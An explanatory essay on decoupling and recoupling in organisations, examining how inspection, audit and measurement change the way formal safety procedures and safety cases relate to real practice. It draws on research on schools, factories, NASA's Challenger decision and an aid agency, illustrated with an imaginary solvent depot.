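# Recoupling and means-ends decoupling: what scrutiny does to formal safety procedures and safety cases

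## What are decoupling and safety cases?

Decoupling is a term from the sociology of organisations for a lasting gap between what an organisation formally declares and what it does or achieves. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule that staff do not carry out in daily work, such as a hospital's written hand-washing policy that few of its doctors follow. In means-ends decoupling, staff carry out the rule, but it has little or no connection to its goal. A factory may, for example, keep exactly to its inspection schedule and still miss the fault that starts a fire. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, consider means-ends decoupling the more common and more consequential form. Recoupling is the reverse process, in which a rule that existed mainly on paper comes to govern actual work, as in a school Hallett studied, where a manager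 began to hold teachers to account.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and air traffic systems write safety cases, usually because a regulator or customer demands one. Decoupling is relevant to safety cases because a safety case formally declares how an organisation keeps people safe, and this may or may not match what happens on the site.

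### Why organisations decouple

The idea of decoupling goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations*, a paper by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They asked why organisations kept adopting formal structure, by which they meant the chart of offices and departments together with the goals and policies that link them. Organisation theory at the time held that complex work needs coordination and that formal rules coordinate well, so organisations with such rules do better than those without. This explanation holds only if people more or less follow the formal structure, and field studies had repeatedly found that they did not. Staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspection was often too vague to coordinate anything.

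Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy. Modern societies hold settled views about what a competent organisation contains, such as a personnel department, proper accounts, licensed professionals and a safety programme. Laws, professional training, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence all express these views. Meyer and Rowan called them "myths", though a myth in their sense need not be false. It presents a social purpose as a technical one and prescribes, like a rule, the proper means of pursuing it. The means may be quite effective, but people accept them as legitimate, and organisations adopt them, without first checking what they do for the work.

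An organisation gains support, money and a better chance of survival by adopting the expected elements, and looks negligent if it leaves them out. In one of the paper's examples, a firm needs safety rules and a safety department once its society has laws and professions concerned with safety. A No Smoking sign protects a building's owner against a charge of negligence and, in extreme cases, against closure by the state, whether or not anyone enforces the ban. Accountants will value the safety department by what such things cost outside the firm, without measuring what it contributes.

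The adopted structure conflicts with the work because rules that come from society at large are general, while work is particular. A standard medical treatment, for example, may make little sense for an individual patient. Rules from different authorities also contradict one another. Meyer and Rowan considered four ways to resolve these conflicts and found all of them inadequate. An organisation can refuse the expected structures, but it then loses the support that comes with them. It can conform rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, until people inside and outside lose patience. It can admit openly that its structure does not fit its work, which destroys the legitimacy it wanted, or it can promise reform, which condemns its current structure.

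Decoupling avoids all four. The organisation keeps its formal structure but lets the work proceed independently of it. Managers delegate to professionals and do not watch them closely. The organisation makes its goals vague and keeps data on results out of view. In the paper's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. A "logic of confidence", the shared assumption that everybody is doing the job properly, holds such an organisation together. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments share this assumption and accept credentials and categories at face value, because doing so is more stable than checking. Inspection openly suspends the assumption of good faith and may uncover things that embarrass everyone, so Meyer and Rowan proposed that decoupled organisations try to minimise both internal and external inspection.

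None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan described the confidence that such ceremony creates as "in no way fraudulent". People who believe in their organisation also commit themselves to making things work backstage, often through informal arrangements that break the rules but keep daily work running. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations serve society worse overall. Later research has found both deliberate and unintended decoupling. *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation* (de Bree and Stoopendaal, 2018), a study of Dutch healthcare inspection, reviews this research. It describes managers who adopt a policy with no intention of carrying it out. It also describes organisations that mean to comply but implement the policy poorly because their members never agree on it, a problem that an inspector looking only for dishonesty will miss.

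The 1977 paper is theoretical and reports no data of its own. It offers six propositions, illustrates them largely with examples from schools, hospitals and public agencies, and suggests studies that might test them. It also limits its claim by placing organisations on a continuum. Schools and government offices, whose output is hard to appraise, are near one end, and firms whose product a buyer can inspect, such as a car, are nearer the other.

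An oil platform or a chemical plant is hard to place on that continuum. Its production is easy to measure, but its protection against a major accident (a rare event with many deaths or very large damage) is hard to measure, because a well-protected plant and a badly protected one can both run for twenty years without one. Outsiders struggle to see what is done, what causes what and what results follow, which institutional theorists call opacity. So we might reasonably expect decoupling in the safety work of an otherwise tightly run firm. The paper is much less useful on what happens when inspectors come anyway and refuse to take things on trust, which they have since done more and more often in what Michael Power called the audit society.

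### Goal-based regulation

A regulator can tell an operator what to do or what to achieve. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high at the edge, while a goal-based rule requires that people not fall over and lets the operator choose a rail, a hedge, a guard or a path that runs somewhere else. GOBAREG's *Conceptual notes & theoretical framework*, from a Flemish research project on this style of regulation, defines a rule as goal-based if it emphasises an outcome, leaves the person under the rule free to choose how to reach it, and neither prescribes nor prohibits specific behaviour. Pure examples are rare, because most real regimes combine goals with at least some guidance or fixed requirements.

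Penny and colleagues, who came from the British aviation regulator and the consultancy Adelard, trace the case for setting safety goals instead of prescribing actions to two British reports, by Robens in 1972 and by Cullen in 1990. Under prescriptive rules, an operator meets its legal duty by carrying out the listed actions. If an accident still happens, the fault seems to lie with the rules and whoever wrote them, and safety comes to look like the regulator's job. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, so they suit new designs badly, and they fix best practice as it stood when they were written. This was a complaint about means-ends decoupling, since a firm could follow every rule and still not be safe.

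Setting goals answers that complaint but makes compliance harder to check. Anyone with a tape measure can check a rail, but to check whether an operator has done enough to keep people from falling, a regulator has to examine and judge the operator's reasons. Penny and colleagues therefore hold that the operator must both produce a safe system and give the regulator explicit evidence that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The more serious the consequences if a claim is wrong, the more rigour the regulator will want in the argument and evidence for it.

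Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the national approach as mainly goal-setting, on the principle that those who create risks are best placed to control them. The most dangerous activities also fall under what HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* calls a permissioning regime, in which work can start or continue only once the regulator has given its consent, issued a licence or accepted a safety case. Offshore oil and gas is the standard example. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006) restates a central recommendation of Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha platform disaster in the North Sea, that the operator or owner of every offshore installation should prepare a safety case and submit it to HSE for acceptance. Running an installation without an accepted safety case is an offence,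 according to HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*.

### What a safety case contains

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, defines a safety case by its purpose, which is to give the reader a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. The definition has four components.

- **The claim** is the statement to be shown, such as "this press will not close on the operator's hand". The word "acceptably" matters here, because absolute safety is unattainable and the claim has to refer to some standard of tolerable risk.
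- **The evidence** is the supporting material: test results, inspections, records from service, and analyses such as fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident.
- **The argument** connects the two, by explaining why this evidence supports that claim.
- **The stated setting** fixes the use and surroundings for which the claim holds. Almost any object is dangerous somewhere, and Kelly invites the reader to try arguing that a house brick is safe.

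In a large system nobody can support the top claim directly, so engineers break it into smaller claims until each rests on something that can be checked. In one of Kelly's worked examples, the top claim is that the control logic of an industrial press is free of faults. Two lines of argument support it, one that the logic meets all its safety requirements and the other that none of the identified software hazards can arise from it. One of the smaller claims is that only a component failure can make the press close unintentionally after the point where it can no longer stop. The evidence for this claim is a fault tree and a set of tests directed at that hazard.

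A safety case needs both evidence and an argument explaining how that evidence shows the system is safe. From reviewing safety cases and talking to other reviewers, Kelly judged that the argument was the part most often neglected. He describes cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables that left the reader to guess how any of it related to safety. This is a practitioner's impression, unsupported by a count. It led him to distinguish between having a document called the Safety Case and having an actual safety case, which requires a compelling argument.

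*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), the British Ministry of Defence's guidance for people who buy and run military equipment, treats the safety case as the argument with all its evidence, and the report as a summary of both at a given stage of the project. Among other things, the evidence must at least show that the project's safety requirements are valid, meaning that they come from thorough analysis and correspond to the system as built, and that the project has implemented its safety management system as defined. These two requirements bear directly on decoupling because, on paper, they oblige a safety case to rule out rules that miss their purpose and rules that nobody follows.

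### From goal to outcome

De Bree and Stoopendaal, adapting a simpler scheme of Bromley and Powell's, distinguish four stages in a safety measure. An organisation sets a goal. It then designs a management system, the documented processes, procedures and instructions intended to reach that goal. Staff put the system into practice, and that practice produces an outcome, which may differ from the goal. A gap can open between any stage and the next.

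An imaginary depot stores flammable solvent in a dozen tanks beside a river. If one tank burns, the goal is to get enough water to its neighbours to stop the fire from spreading. A diesel pump draws the water from the river. The management system contains a test procedure that requires a technician to start the pump every Monday, run it for thirty minutes with the outlet valve shut, write down the pressure and sign the sheet. Practice is what the technician actually does on Monday. The real outcome is whether enough water reaches the neighbouring tanks during a fire.

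The link from goal to management system is broken from the start. With the valve shut, hardly any water moves, so a good pressure reading shows that the engine starts and the pump turns, but not how much water would reach the farthest tank. Anyone can see this by comparing the goal with the procedure, without visiting the depot.

Suppose the depot's engineers add a yearly flow test at the farthest hydrant, so the written system now fits the goal. The link from management system to practice can still fail. The flow test is postponed to next year because it floods the yard. The technician, short of time, runs the pump for three minutes, hears nothing wrong and records thirty. He does not think the pump is broken, because it has started every Monday for nine years, and he spends the time he saves on a leaking valve that worries him more.

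Suppose next that the technicians follow the whole procedure: they run the pump for the full half hour, record honest figures and test the flow every April. In a dry September a tank catches fire. The river has fallen below the pump's intake, and the pump sucks air. The link from practice to real outcome has failed, although the work matched the procedure and the procedure had looked sound. An investigator could afterwards call this a flaw in the procedure, which took no account of river levels, so this case is not sharply distinct from the shut valve. Both are means-ends decoupling if staff follow the rules, whereas the three-minute run is policy-practice decoupling.

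The depot's safety case would claim that the site can contain a tank fire, and would offer the signed sheets as evidence. After the three-minute runs, the sheets are false. With the valve shut, they are accurate but mostly irrelevant to the claim. In the year of the low river, they are accurate and relevant, but the claim is still false. A regulator who reads the safety case at a desk sees the same signatures each time. Scrutiny, whether by inspection, audit, licensing, inquiry or public pressure, can go beyond the file, but it may fix one of these problems and leave another. The question is which problems get fixed when someone checks.

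## How does outside pressure turn a paper rule into real practice?

The three-minute pump run at the riverside depot is probably the easiest problem for a visitor to fix. The procedure requires thirty minutes because a diesel engine can start normally and overheat fifteen minutes later. A supervisor could stand beside the technician on Monday mornings, or the company could fit a recorder to the engine. Either would likely lead to thirty-minute tests within a week or two. The technician would then have less time for his leaking valve, and he might take the recorder as an insult.

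Recoupling has had costs of this kind in several of the organisations that researchers have studied closely. These were mostly schools, factories and offices, so the studies are only indirect evidence about hazardous plants. They are more useful for understanding how recoupling happens, because the researchers recorded who started checking, how staff responded and roughly how long the change took.

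### A manager who starts to enforce

Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), an ethnography of an urban elementary school in the United States, did the most to define recoupling. When Hallett did his fieldwork, from 1999 to 2001, accountability was a widely shared ideal in American education. On paper it meant that schools should set standards, measure whether pupils met them and hold teachers responsible for the results. The school had adopted this ideal, but it had little effect on the classroom, much as in the decoupling Meyer and Rowan had described. Teachers largely decided for themselves how to teach and grade, and earlier administrators let them.

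This changed under a new principal, whom Hallett calls Mrs Kox. The ideal of accountability had not changed, but she had a mandate to make the school accountable and took it literally. She went into classrooms, monitored lessons and looked into how teachers graded.

Teachers called the result "turmoil". Some of this was ordinary resentment at surveillance, but Hallett also attributes it to uncertainty. Under the old arrangement, teachers knew what a working day involved and what the principal would leave alone. Once it ended, they no longer knew which of their habits were acceptable. As they talked to one another, they came to remember the earlier years as orderly and efficient, blamed the new oversight for the disorder, and organised against the principal. *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), a short overview of this line of research, describes how a seemingly rational policy took on an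 irrational meaning through the staff's social interactions.

The study covers one school and one principal, and a more tactful manager might have had an easier time. Hallett and Hawbaker (2020), in *The Case for an Inhabited Institutionalism in Organizational Research*, argue against explaining change in organisations by the actions of purposeful individuals. They want researchers to study interactions between people, and how tightly those interactions are tied to the organisation and to the wider ideals it has adopted. On this view, Kox's decision to enforce the policy began the recoupling, but the teachers' conversations about it did much to shape what the policy came to mean in the school.

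Other school leaders also enforced outside policy. *Negotiating Policy Meanings in School Administrative Practice*, a study of formal school meetings under high-stakes accountability, describes leaders who promoted the policy's legitimacy, negotiated its meaning with teachers and tried to compel them to cooperate. In *Organizational Routines as Coupling Mechanisms*, Spillane, Parise and Sherer (2011) found that leaders in four schools responded to similar pressure by building the policy into regular routines that standardised and monitored teaching. This made the policy less dependent on a principal's personal attention. The equivalent at the depot would be a recorder whose log a supervisor reviews every month, rather than checks that depend on the supervisor remembering to visit.

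### Staff hired to keep up appearances

A manager who believes in a rule can start enforcing it at once. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, described a much slower process in a government agency in a post-communist country, where the people in charge did not believe in the rule. The rule required officials to base budget allocations on formal analysis, where previously they had used their own discretion. Tilcsik's account has roughly five steps.

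1. The agency adopted the policy under outside pressure. Its leaders, whose outlook the communist period had shaped, objected to it on ideological grounds, so they adopted it symbolically and went on dividing the money in the old way.
2. Keeping up the appearance of compliance took skill. Somebody had to produce the analyses that the policy called for, and the existing officials could not or would not, so the agency brought in people with the right training.
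3. The newcomers took the policy seriously. Their training had taught them that this was how one ought to make a budget, and they had little attachment to the old methods.
4. The newcomers grew in number and influence as members of the older group left or lost ground.
5. The analyses began to determine where the money went, and the gap between policy and practice closed.

The measures that the leaders took to protect the gap unintentionally closed it, and nobody outside the agency had to discover the deception. This effect depends on conditions that are often absent. The pretence has to be difficult enough to need experts. Putting up a No Smoking sign takes no expertise, so an owner who ignores the sign never has to hire anyone who believes in the rule. The experts also have to work inside the organisation and stay long enough to gain some say over decisions. A firm that buys its safety documents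 from outside doesn't gain employees who might later insist on following them.

The agency is again a single case, but a larger study of a different subject supports the same conclusion. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared the measures employers used to bring more women and minorities into management. Diversity training, which spreads the goal across everyone, was among the least effective. The broadest gains came where employers made somebody responsible for the goal, through a staff position, a committee or an affirmative action plan. Other measures also worked better in workplaces that had such a structure. The study is observational, and employers who appoint a responsible person may care more about the goal to begin with. Still, it suggests that a formal commitment is more likely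 to change practice when it is part of somebody's job.

### Repeated measurement

American law schools had no such internal converts at first. Many deans thought the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings were crude and harmful, and would have liked to ignore them. *The Discipline of Rankings* (Sauder and Espeland, 2009) examined why they could not, using a large set of interviews with law school administrators and faculty. It found that the rankings had affected admissions, scholarships, career services and how deans thought about their own schools.

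Part of the reason is the form of the measure. The magazine published a new ranking every year, so a school could not respond to it once and then ignore it. The ranking reduced each school to a number that applicants, employers, alumni and university presidents could understand without knowing anything about legal education. It also put every school on the same scale, where small differences in the underlying figures could move a school several places. A school that improved slightly could still fall if its rivals improved more.

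Sauder and Espeland draw on Michel Foucault's idea that people who are continuously observed learn to supervise themselves. Administrators worried about the next ranking and began to consider its effect before making decisions. Some became absorbed in working out how to raise the number. Even deans who wanted to dispute the ranking became involved with it, because they had to study its formula and collect data on its faults. Sauder and Espeland conclude that whether decoupling survives depends partly on how far members adopt the outside standard in their own thinking, as well as on how strongly outsiders enforce it and how much an organisation can hide.

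This is recoupling in a somewhat extended sense, because the law schools never adopted the ranking as a rule. But the case shows that pressure can tie work closely to an outside standard even when no one inside wants it and no regulator can order it.

It is less clear whether the effect outlasts the measuring. Hand-washing in hospitals is a good test because electronic badges can record whether each nurse or doctor washes at the right moments. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) analysed such records from 42 American hospitals. Individual monitoring raised compliance considerably, but the improvement gradually faded. When hospitals stopped the monitoring, compliance among the people who had been monitored fell below its original level. Staats, Dai and colleagues suspect that the badges had displaced some of the staff's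 own motivation to wash. If this holds for other rules, an organisation can recouple under observation and then comply less than it did before once the observers leave. The staff in Tilcsik's agency, who believed in the policy, would presumably have kept to it without anyone watching.

### Trust between the checker and the checked

Measurement also fails if the people being measured can falsify what the checkers see. Egels-Zandén first studied Chinese factories that made toys for Swedish retailers in 2004. The retailers had codes of conduct on matters such as working hours, pay and safety, and sent auditors to check that suppliers followed them. He relied largely on interviews with workers outside the audit process, because the factories had learned to deceive the auditors. He found that the factories' formal compliance hid widespread violations.

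*Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (2014) reports on a return to four of these suppliers in 2009. In 2004 the four had violated most of the codes' requirements and deliberately shown auditors something different from their real practice. Five years later they complied with most of the requirements and had brought their practice back in line with their policy. Few researchers had followed the same suppliers over time, and earlier work had given little reason to expect such an improvement.

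The study covered only four factories and had no comparison group, so it cannot show what caused the improvement. Between the two visits, Western companies recalled millions of Chinese-made toys, China introduced a new labour contract law, and factories in the south of the country found it harder to recruit workers. Any of these could have improved conditions. More trusting relations between suppliers and the people who checked them probably also helped. Factory managers have a strong reason to keep two sets of books when they expect to lose an order over an honest overtime record, and much less reason when they expect the buyer to stay and help sort out the overtime.

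*Virtue out of Necessity?* (Locke, Amengual and Mangla, 2009) provides better evidence for this last mechanism. It studied the suppliers of a global clothing company and compared auditing that relies on inspection and the threat of lost business with auditing in which auditors and managers work through problems together. It found the cooperative approach more promising for lasting improvement. Auditors using that approach pointed out violations and also helped factories find the causes in how production was organised, for example in how managers planned the work.

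Even when relations are good, as in the toy factories, buyers still have reason to monitor their suppliers. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act kept a formal commitment to find and report their own violations between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Close inspection and voluntary commitment therefore seem to work together, though the plants that most need to change are the hardest to reach this way.

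The mechanisms also work at very different speeds. Kox changed teachers' work during Hallett's fieldwork, while the toy suppliers had up to five years between visits, and change at the budget agency had to wait until its staff changed. Investigators who return six months after an accident may find enforcement and new measurements in place, but they can hardly tell yet whether the people who now hold the relevant jobs believe in the rule.

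### Is recoupling an improvement?

The further a rule is from its goal, the less one can infer from the fact that people now follow it. In the toy factories, it seems fair to treat recoupling as the solution to decoupling, because the rules are very close to their goals. A limit on working hours is meant to stop people working too many hours, so a factory that really keeps to the limit has achieved most of what the rule was for. The same is true of a rule that a machine must have a guard over its blade.

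In schools, the measure is further from the goal, because a test score is only an indicator of what a pupil has learned. In *Accountability Policy, School Organization, and Classroom Practice*, Diamond (2012) studied how accountability policy affected teaching in Chicago elementary schools. He found what he calls partial recoupling, in which the policy influenced the content teachers covered more than how they taught it. Teachers could also game the policy by attending to what it measured and otherwise continuing much as before.

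Diamond and Spillane's *High-Stakes Accountability in Urban Elementary Schools* (2004) gives an earlier example. They compared high-performing schools in Chicago with schools on probation for low scores. The schools on probation concentrated on the grades and subjects that counted towards their status, and on pupils who were close to the required mark. The high-performing schools aimed their efforts at pupils more generally. For a school on probation, this focus was a sensible response to the rule, because it was the easiest way to gain the extra points it needed. Taking accountability seriously therefore led these schools to give less help to pupils far below the mark.

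Law schools responded to the rankings in similar ways. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) reported that schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, and that some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes whose students the ranking did not count. The ranking changed whom these schools admitted and how they spent their money, so they had not decoupled in the usual sense. But moving students into a part-time programme does not improve the quality of legal education.

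Teachers can therefore play the system in two ways, and an inspector would need different evidence to detect each. A teacher who writes one lesson plan for the principal and teaches another lesson has kept the gap between policy and practice and hidden it better. An unannounced lesson observation would expose this. A teacher who drops science to make time for the tested subjects has closed that gap, but may have harmed the pupils' education. This teacher would pass the same observation, and an inspector would find any harm only by checking what the pupils had learned overall.

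Recoupling can also remove the informal arrangements that, as Meyer and Rowan noted, keep daily work running. When railway unions work to rule, staff put pressure on their employer by following the rulebook exactly, and trains run late because the timetable depends on small deviations from it. A well-meaning new supervisor who stops every deviation may cause the same disruption.

None of this justifies leaving the gap between rule and practice alone. An unexamined informal arrangement may be a sensible adaptation or may lead to an accident, and the people involved often cannot tell which. The teachers in Hallett's study preferred the old arrangement, but their preference is poor evidence that pupils did better under it. A manager who plans to enforce a neglected rule has good reason to find out first why people neglect it. The depot's technician could explain in two minutes that he cuts the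 test short to work on the valve, and the company might then decide to give him an assistant.

### Changing the rule to fit the work

So far, the work has changed to match the rule. An organisation can also rewrite the rule to describe what people already do. The depot could change "thirty minutes" to "three minutes" on the test sheet, and the technician's records would then be accurate without any change to his Monday routine.

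Changing a rule is sometimes better than enforcing it. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules and contrasted two views of them. In one, experts work out the best way to do a job and write it down, and any departure is an error or a violation for managers to correct. In the other, rules are always incomplete, and skilled workers have to adapt them to situations that the writers did not foresee. Hale and Borys see strengths in both views, and recommend that organisations monitor how people use rules, treat departures as information, and revise or scrap rules that do not work. A procedure that every competent technician ignores may well be a bad one, and enforcing it would make the plant less safe.

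But an organisation can use the same remedy when the rule was right. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this happened at NASA and its contractor before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design assumed that hot gas would not damage them. Gas did damage them, starting with the second shuttle flight in 1981. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and accepted a certain amount of erosion. When later flights brought more damage, they widened the limits again. In January 1986 a joint failed on Challenger, and all seven people aboard died.

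Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and she stressed that the engineers mostly followed NASA's own procedures. They wrote up their analyses and presented them at formal reviews. At each stage, the condition of the hardware roughly matched the written standard of acceptable risk, because the standard had moved. An auditor who only compared the two would have found little to report.

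Whether a revision is sound or a retreat depends on whether the reason for it relates to the rule's goal. Suppose the depot's engineers measure the pump's temperature and find that every fault they care about shows up within twelve minutes. They can shorten the test to twelve minutes, which saves the technician time and still serves the test's purpose. If they instead write "three minutes" because that is how long he runs it, they have no such evidence, and an engine that overheats after ten minutes will pass every Monday. The same distinction applies when AI developers rewrite their published safety policies. A reader would want to know what the developer has learned about the danger since it wrote the old version, and whether the new version would still have been acceptable if the old one had been easy to comply with.

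Under the three-minute rule, the depot's records are accurate and its technician follows the procedure exactly. A means-ends gap has replaced the policy-practice gap.

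## How can a rule be followed faithfully and still miss its purpose?

The depot's three-minute pump test misses its purpose because somebody weakened the rule. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, by Bromley and Powell, argues that an unchanged rule can also miss its purpose once outsiders begin to check that people follow it. When Meyer and Rowan wrote in the 1970s, an organisation could adopt a policy for show and expect few questions. Since then, management science has gained influence and the public has come to expect accountability and transparency. Bromley and Powell argue that organisations therefore face growing pressure to bring practice into line with policy, on subjects from environmental protection to staff morale. This pressure makes it hard to leave a policy on paper, so the organisation carries it out. If the policy was never a good way to reach its goal, the gap between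 policy and practice is replaced by a gap between what staff do and what they achieve.

Policy-practice decoupling is likely where nobody monitors, evaluates or punishes. According to *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a review of research on both, means-ends decoupling needs nearly the opposite conditions. The organisation implements and evaluates its policies, and people's daily work changes, but there is little or no evidence that the new work serves the organisation's goals. Staff sometimes know this but carry on because an accounting or evaluation system calls for the activity.

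Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to grow more complex, to reform themselves endlessly and to divert resources from their core goals. These effects follow fairly directly from trying to evaluate work whose results are hard to see. Managers of a chemical plant can prove little from its accident record, so they point to activity, such as audits completed and staff trained. Arranging, recording and reporting this activity requires more posts and committees. Nobody can show that a reform worked either, because there were no accidents in the year before a new training course or in the year after it, so the next reviewer can always recommend something more. The engineer who fills in the reports also has less time to walk round the plant.

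### Why stricter enforcement can make things worse

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, made the stronger claim that the measures that make people comply can keep them from reaching the goal, so an attempt to close one gap may open or widen the other. His argument concerned voluntary sustainability standards, such as the Fairtrade label on cocoa and coffee. A shopper cannot tell from a bar of chocolate whether the farm treated its workers well, so she has to rely on the label.

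Opacity has several sources in this setting. A cocoa farmer's poverty has economic, social, political and historical causes that affect one another, so a firm that sincerely wants to help may not know how. Practices differ widely between regions, and a newcomer who learns by imitation can easily copy the wrong practice. Much of the behaviour is also invisible to outsiders, because it happens in remote places and leaves no trace in the product, so a firm that wants the label without the expense can pretend to comply.

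Standard setters have an answer to each of these problems. They write detailed, uniform rules, which tell firms and farmers what to attend to and leave little room for convenient interpretations. They offer rewards, such as a higher price or access to selective buyers, and back them with inspections and the threat of losing the label. The Fair Labor Association, for example, sends auditors unannounced to large, high-risk makers of clothing and footwear, which makes it more likely to find violations. Standard setters also train producers in a standard set of best practices, which makes farms more alike and so easier to inspect. Wijen expects these measures to raise compliance.

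However, reaching the goal may require the flexibility that these measures remove. A rule aimed at one visible problem can move the harm elsewhere. Many standards ban child labour outright. Wijen cites a report by critics of Fairtrade in which small farmers complained that enforcing the ban risked reducing family incomes and, as a result, children's chances of going to school. A uniform rule can also suit one place and fail in another, or go out of date, as when a standard sets a quota for a fish stock and the fish then migrate. Strict rules can also forbid local farming methods that would serve the goal better than the official ones.

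Wijen's claim is about remedies, and it does not rule out an organisation having both gaps, which can easily happen. The claim is also theoretical, as his paper illustrates its propositions without testing them. A few farmers' complaints cannot show how many children left school. He notes that studies disagree about the effects of sustainability standards, with some reporting benefits and others reporting little or no effect, or even a negative relationship.

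Wijen does not expect the trade-off in fields where outsiders can easily see what people do and what results. In athletics, he suggests, strict doping tests need not get in the way of fair play. Some safety work is similar. An inspector can insist on a blade guard, for example, with little harm to the goal. But he counts traffic safety among the opaque fields, and protection against major accidents probably belongs there too.

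### A permit to weld

Suppose the company that owns the riverside depot also runs thirty others. Welding near a solvent tank can ignite vapour, so the company's original rule requires each site's supervisor to make sure the area is safe before a welder starts. Vapour moves with the wind, the temperature and the slope of the ground, and each depot has developed its own precautions. Head office cannot see a twenty-minute job in progress, and most careless jobs end without a fire. Some supervisors check the area carefully, while others glance round and approve the job.

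After a fire at one depot, head office replaces the rule with a permit copied from its best-run site. The supervisor must take one reading with a vapour detector at the spot where the welder will work, no more than thirty minutes before the job starts, then tick twelve boxes and sign. Auditors visit without warning, and a supervisor who cannot produce a permit loses his bonus. Within a year almost every job has a permit. The supervisors who used to approve jobs with a nod now take a reading, so the permit has probably made welding safer at their depots.

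A careful supervisor at the riverside depot used to test for solvent vapour both in the work area and in a storm drain twenty metres from the tanks, where the vapour collects because it is heavier than air. He tested again when the wind dropped in the afternoon. The permit has no box for the drain or for a second reading. He keeps up his old checks for a while, but each job now takes more paperwork and the auditors never ask about the drain. His successor learns the job from the form. One still afternoon, an hour after the reading, vapour drifts out of the drain and reaches a welder who has a valid permit.

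If the company withdrew the permit, the careless supervisors would probably go back to approving work with a nod. Wijen thinks nobody can entirely remove this dilemma in a highly opaque field, but proposes ways to reduce it.

One remedy is to think through a rule's indirect effects before imposing it, using scenarios or simulations if needed. In a very poor region, this might lead to a standard that limits children's hours and tasks and requires employers to provide schooling, rather than one that bans child labour outright. At the depots, the company might ask what supervisors will do once every welding job takes an extra hour. If they put off repairs to corroded brackets, the permit could prevent a fire but contribute to a pipe collapse. The company might then remove the boxes from the permit that have nothing to do with ignition.

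Another remedy is to get people to adopt the goal as their own. Wijen suggests selecting adopters carefully, training them in what the standard is for and encouraging them to share experience, as some standards do through farmers' clubs. People who care about the goal need fewer and simpler rules, so it is safer to give them discretion. The company could teach its supervisors how past fires started and let them compare near misses. A supervisor who understands why vapour collects in low places will look for the drain even if it isn't on a checklist. Wijen admits that it would be naive to expect people who joined purely for gain to start caring about the goal.

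The last is to keep a few core principles for everyone and add rules for particular circumstances, which Wijen calls niche institutions. His example of a principle that should apply everywhere is workers' safety. Small fisheries in developing countries, however, have little data and need a different standard from the large ones that the Marine Stewardship Council certifies. The company could keep the reading and the signature at all its sites and require a second reading wherever there are open drains.

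Each of these changes restores some freedom to the supervisor who wants to avoid effort. He can claim that his site is special, or that he understands vapour well enough to skip the reading. A safety case is about as tailored as possible, since the operator writes it for one installation and its hazards. In principle this should protect it from the rigidity Wijen describes, though the protection would be weak if operators all copied the same document.

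### Counting toilets

Something similar happened at a real international aid organisation, where staff took a measure more seriously than head office had apparently intended. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) reports a study of the organisation over several years, under the pseudonym TDO. TDO had a British head office and an office in Asia, and worked on energy, food, water, climate change and poverty. People in donor countries had grown more concerned about whether aid organisations managed their money rationally. In response, head office introduced "beneficiary statistics", a count of the people its projects had reached, throughout the organisation.

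The Asian office had been good at small pilot projects that found new local solutions. Once beneficiaries were being counted, it turned to repeating existing projects, because each repetition added more of them. External consultants who evaluated the office wrote that it was doing this simply to gain a few thousand more beneficiaries. It also avoided campaigning for policy changes, whose beneficiaries are hard to count and whose effects often take years to appear. The goal of improving health gave way to what the study calls "counting toilets". The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that local people were healthier. The director for Asian operations told the researchers that the result was a success "in the books" but a failure "for us".

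The staff had complied with the new measure, and nothing in the account suggests that they faked the figures. An auditor might have found as many toilets in the ground as the staff had reported. The effect on health is less clear, because a lack of evidence that it improved does not show that it didn't. But the consultants and the office's director agreed that the work had changed for the worse.

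The British director told the researchers that he had introduced the count only to give supporters some sense of the scale of the organisation's work. He knew that it could not capture the value of what staff did in the field, and he was frustrated that some of them had come to think the count mattered most. Ramoglou and colleagues conclude that he had expected the staff to treat the count as a ceremony but had never told them so. They call this "the institutional game", in which the people who promote a practice silently expect others to adopt it only for show.

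A sentence such as "we must perform well on this metric" can be misunderstood. A director who says it may believe in the metric, doubt it but still intend to enforce it, or hope that everyone will produce the figures and get on with their real work. Colleagues who share his background can often guess which he means, but staff in an office on another continent may not. The director gave this account after the count had done its damage, when he had some reason to distance himself from it, so it is weak evidence of what he intended at the start.

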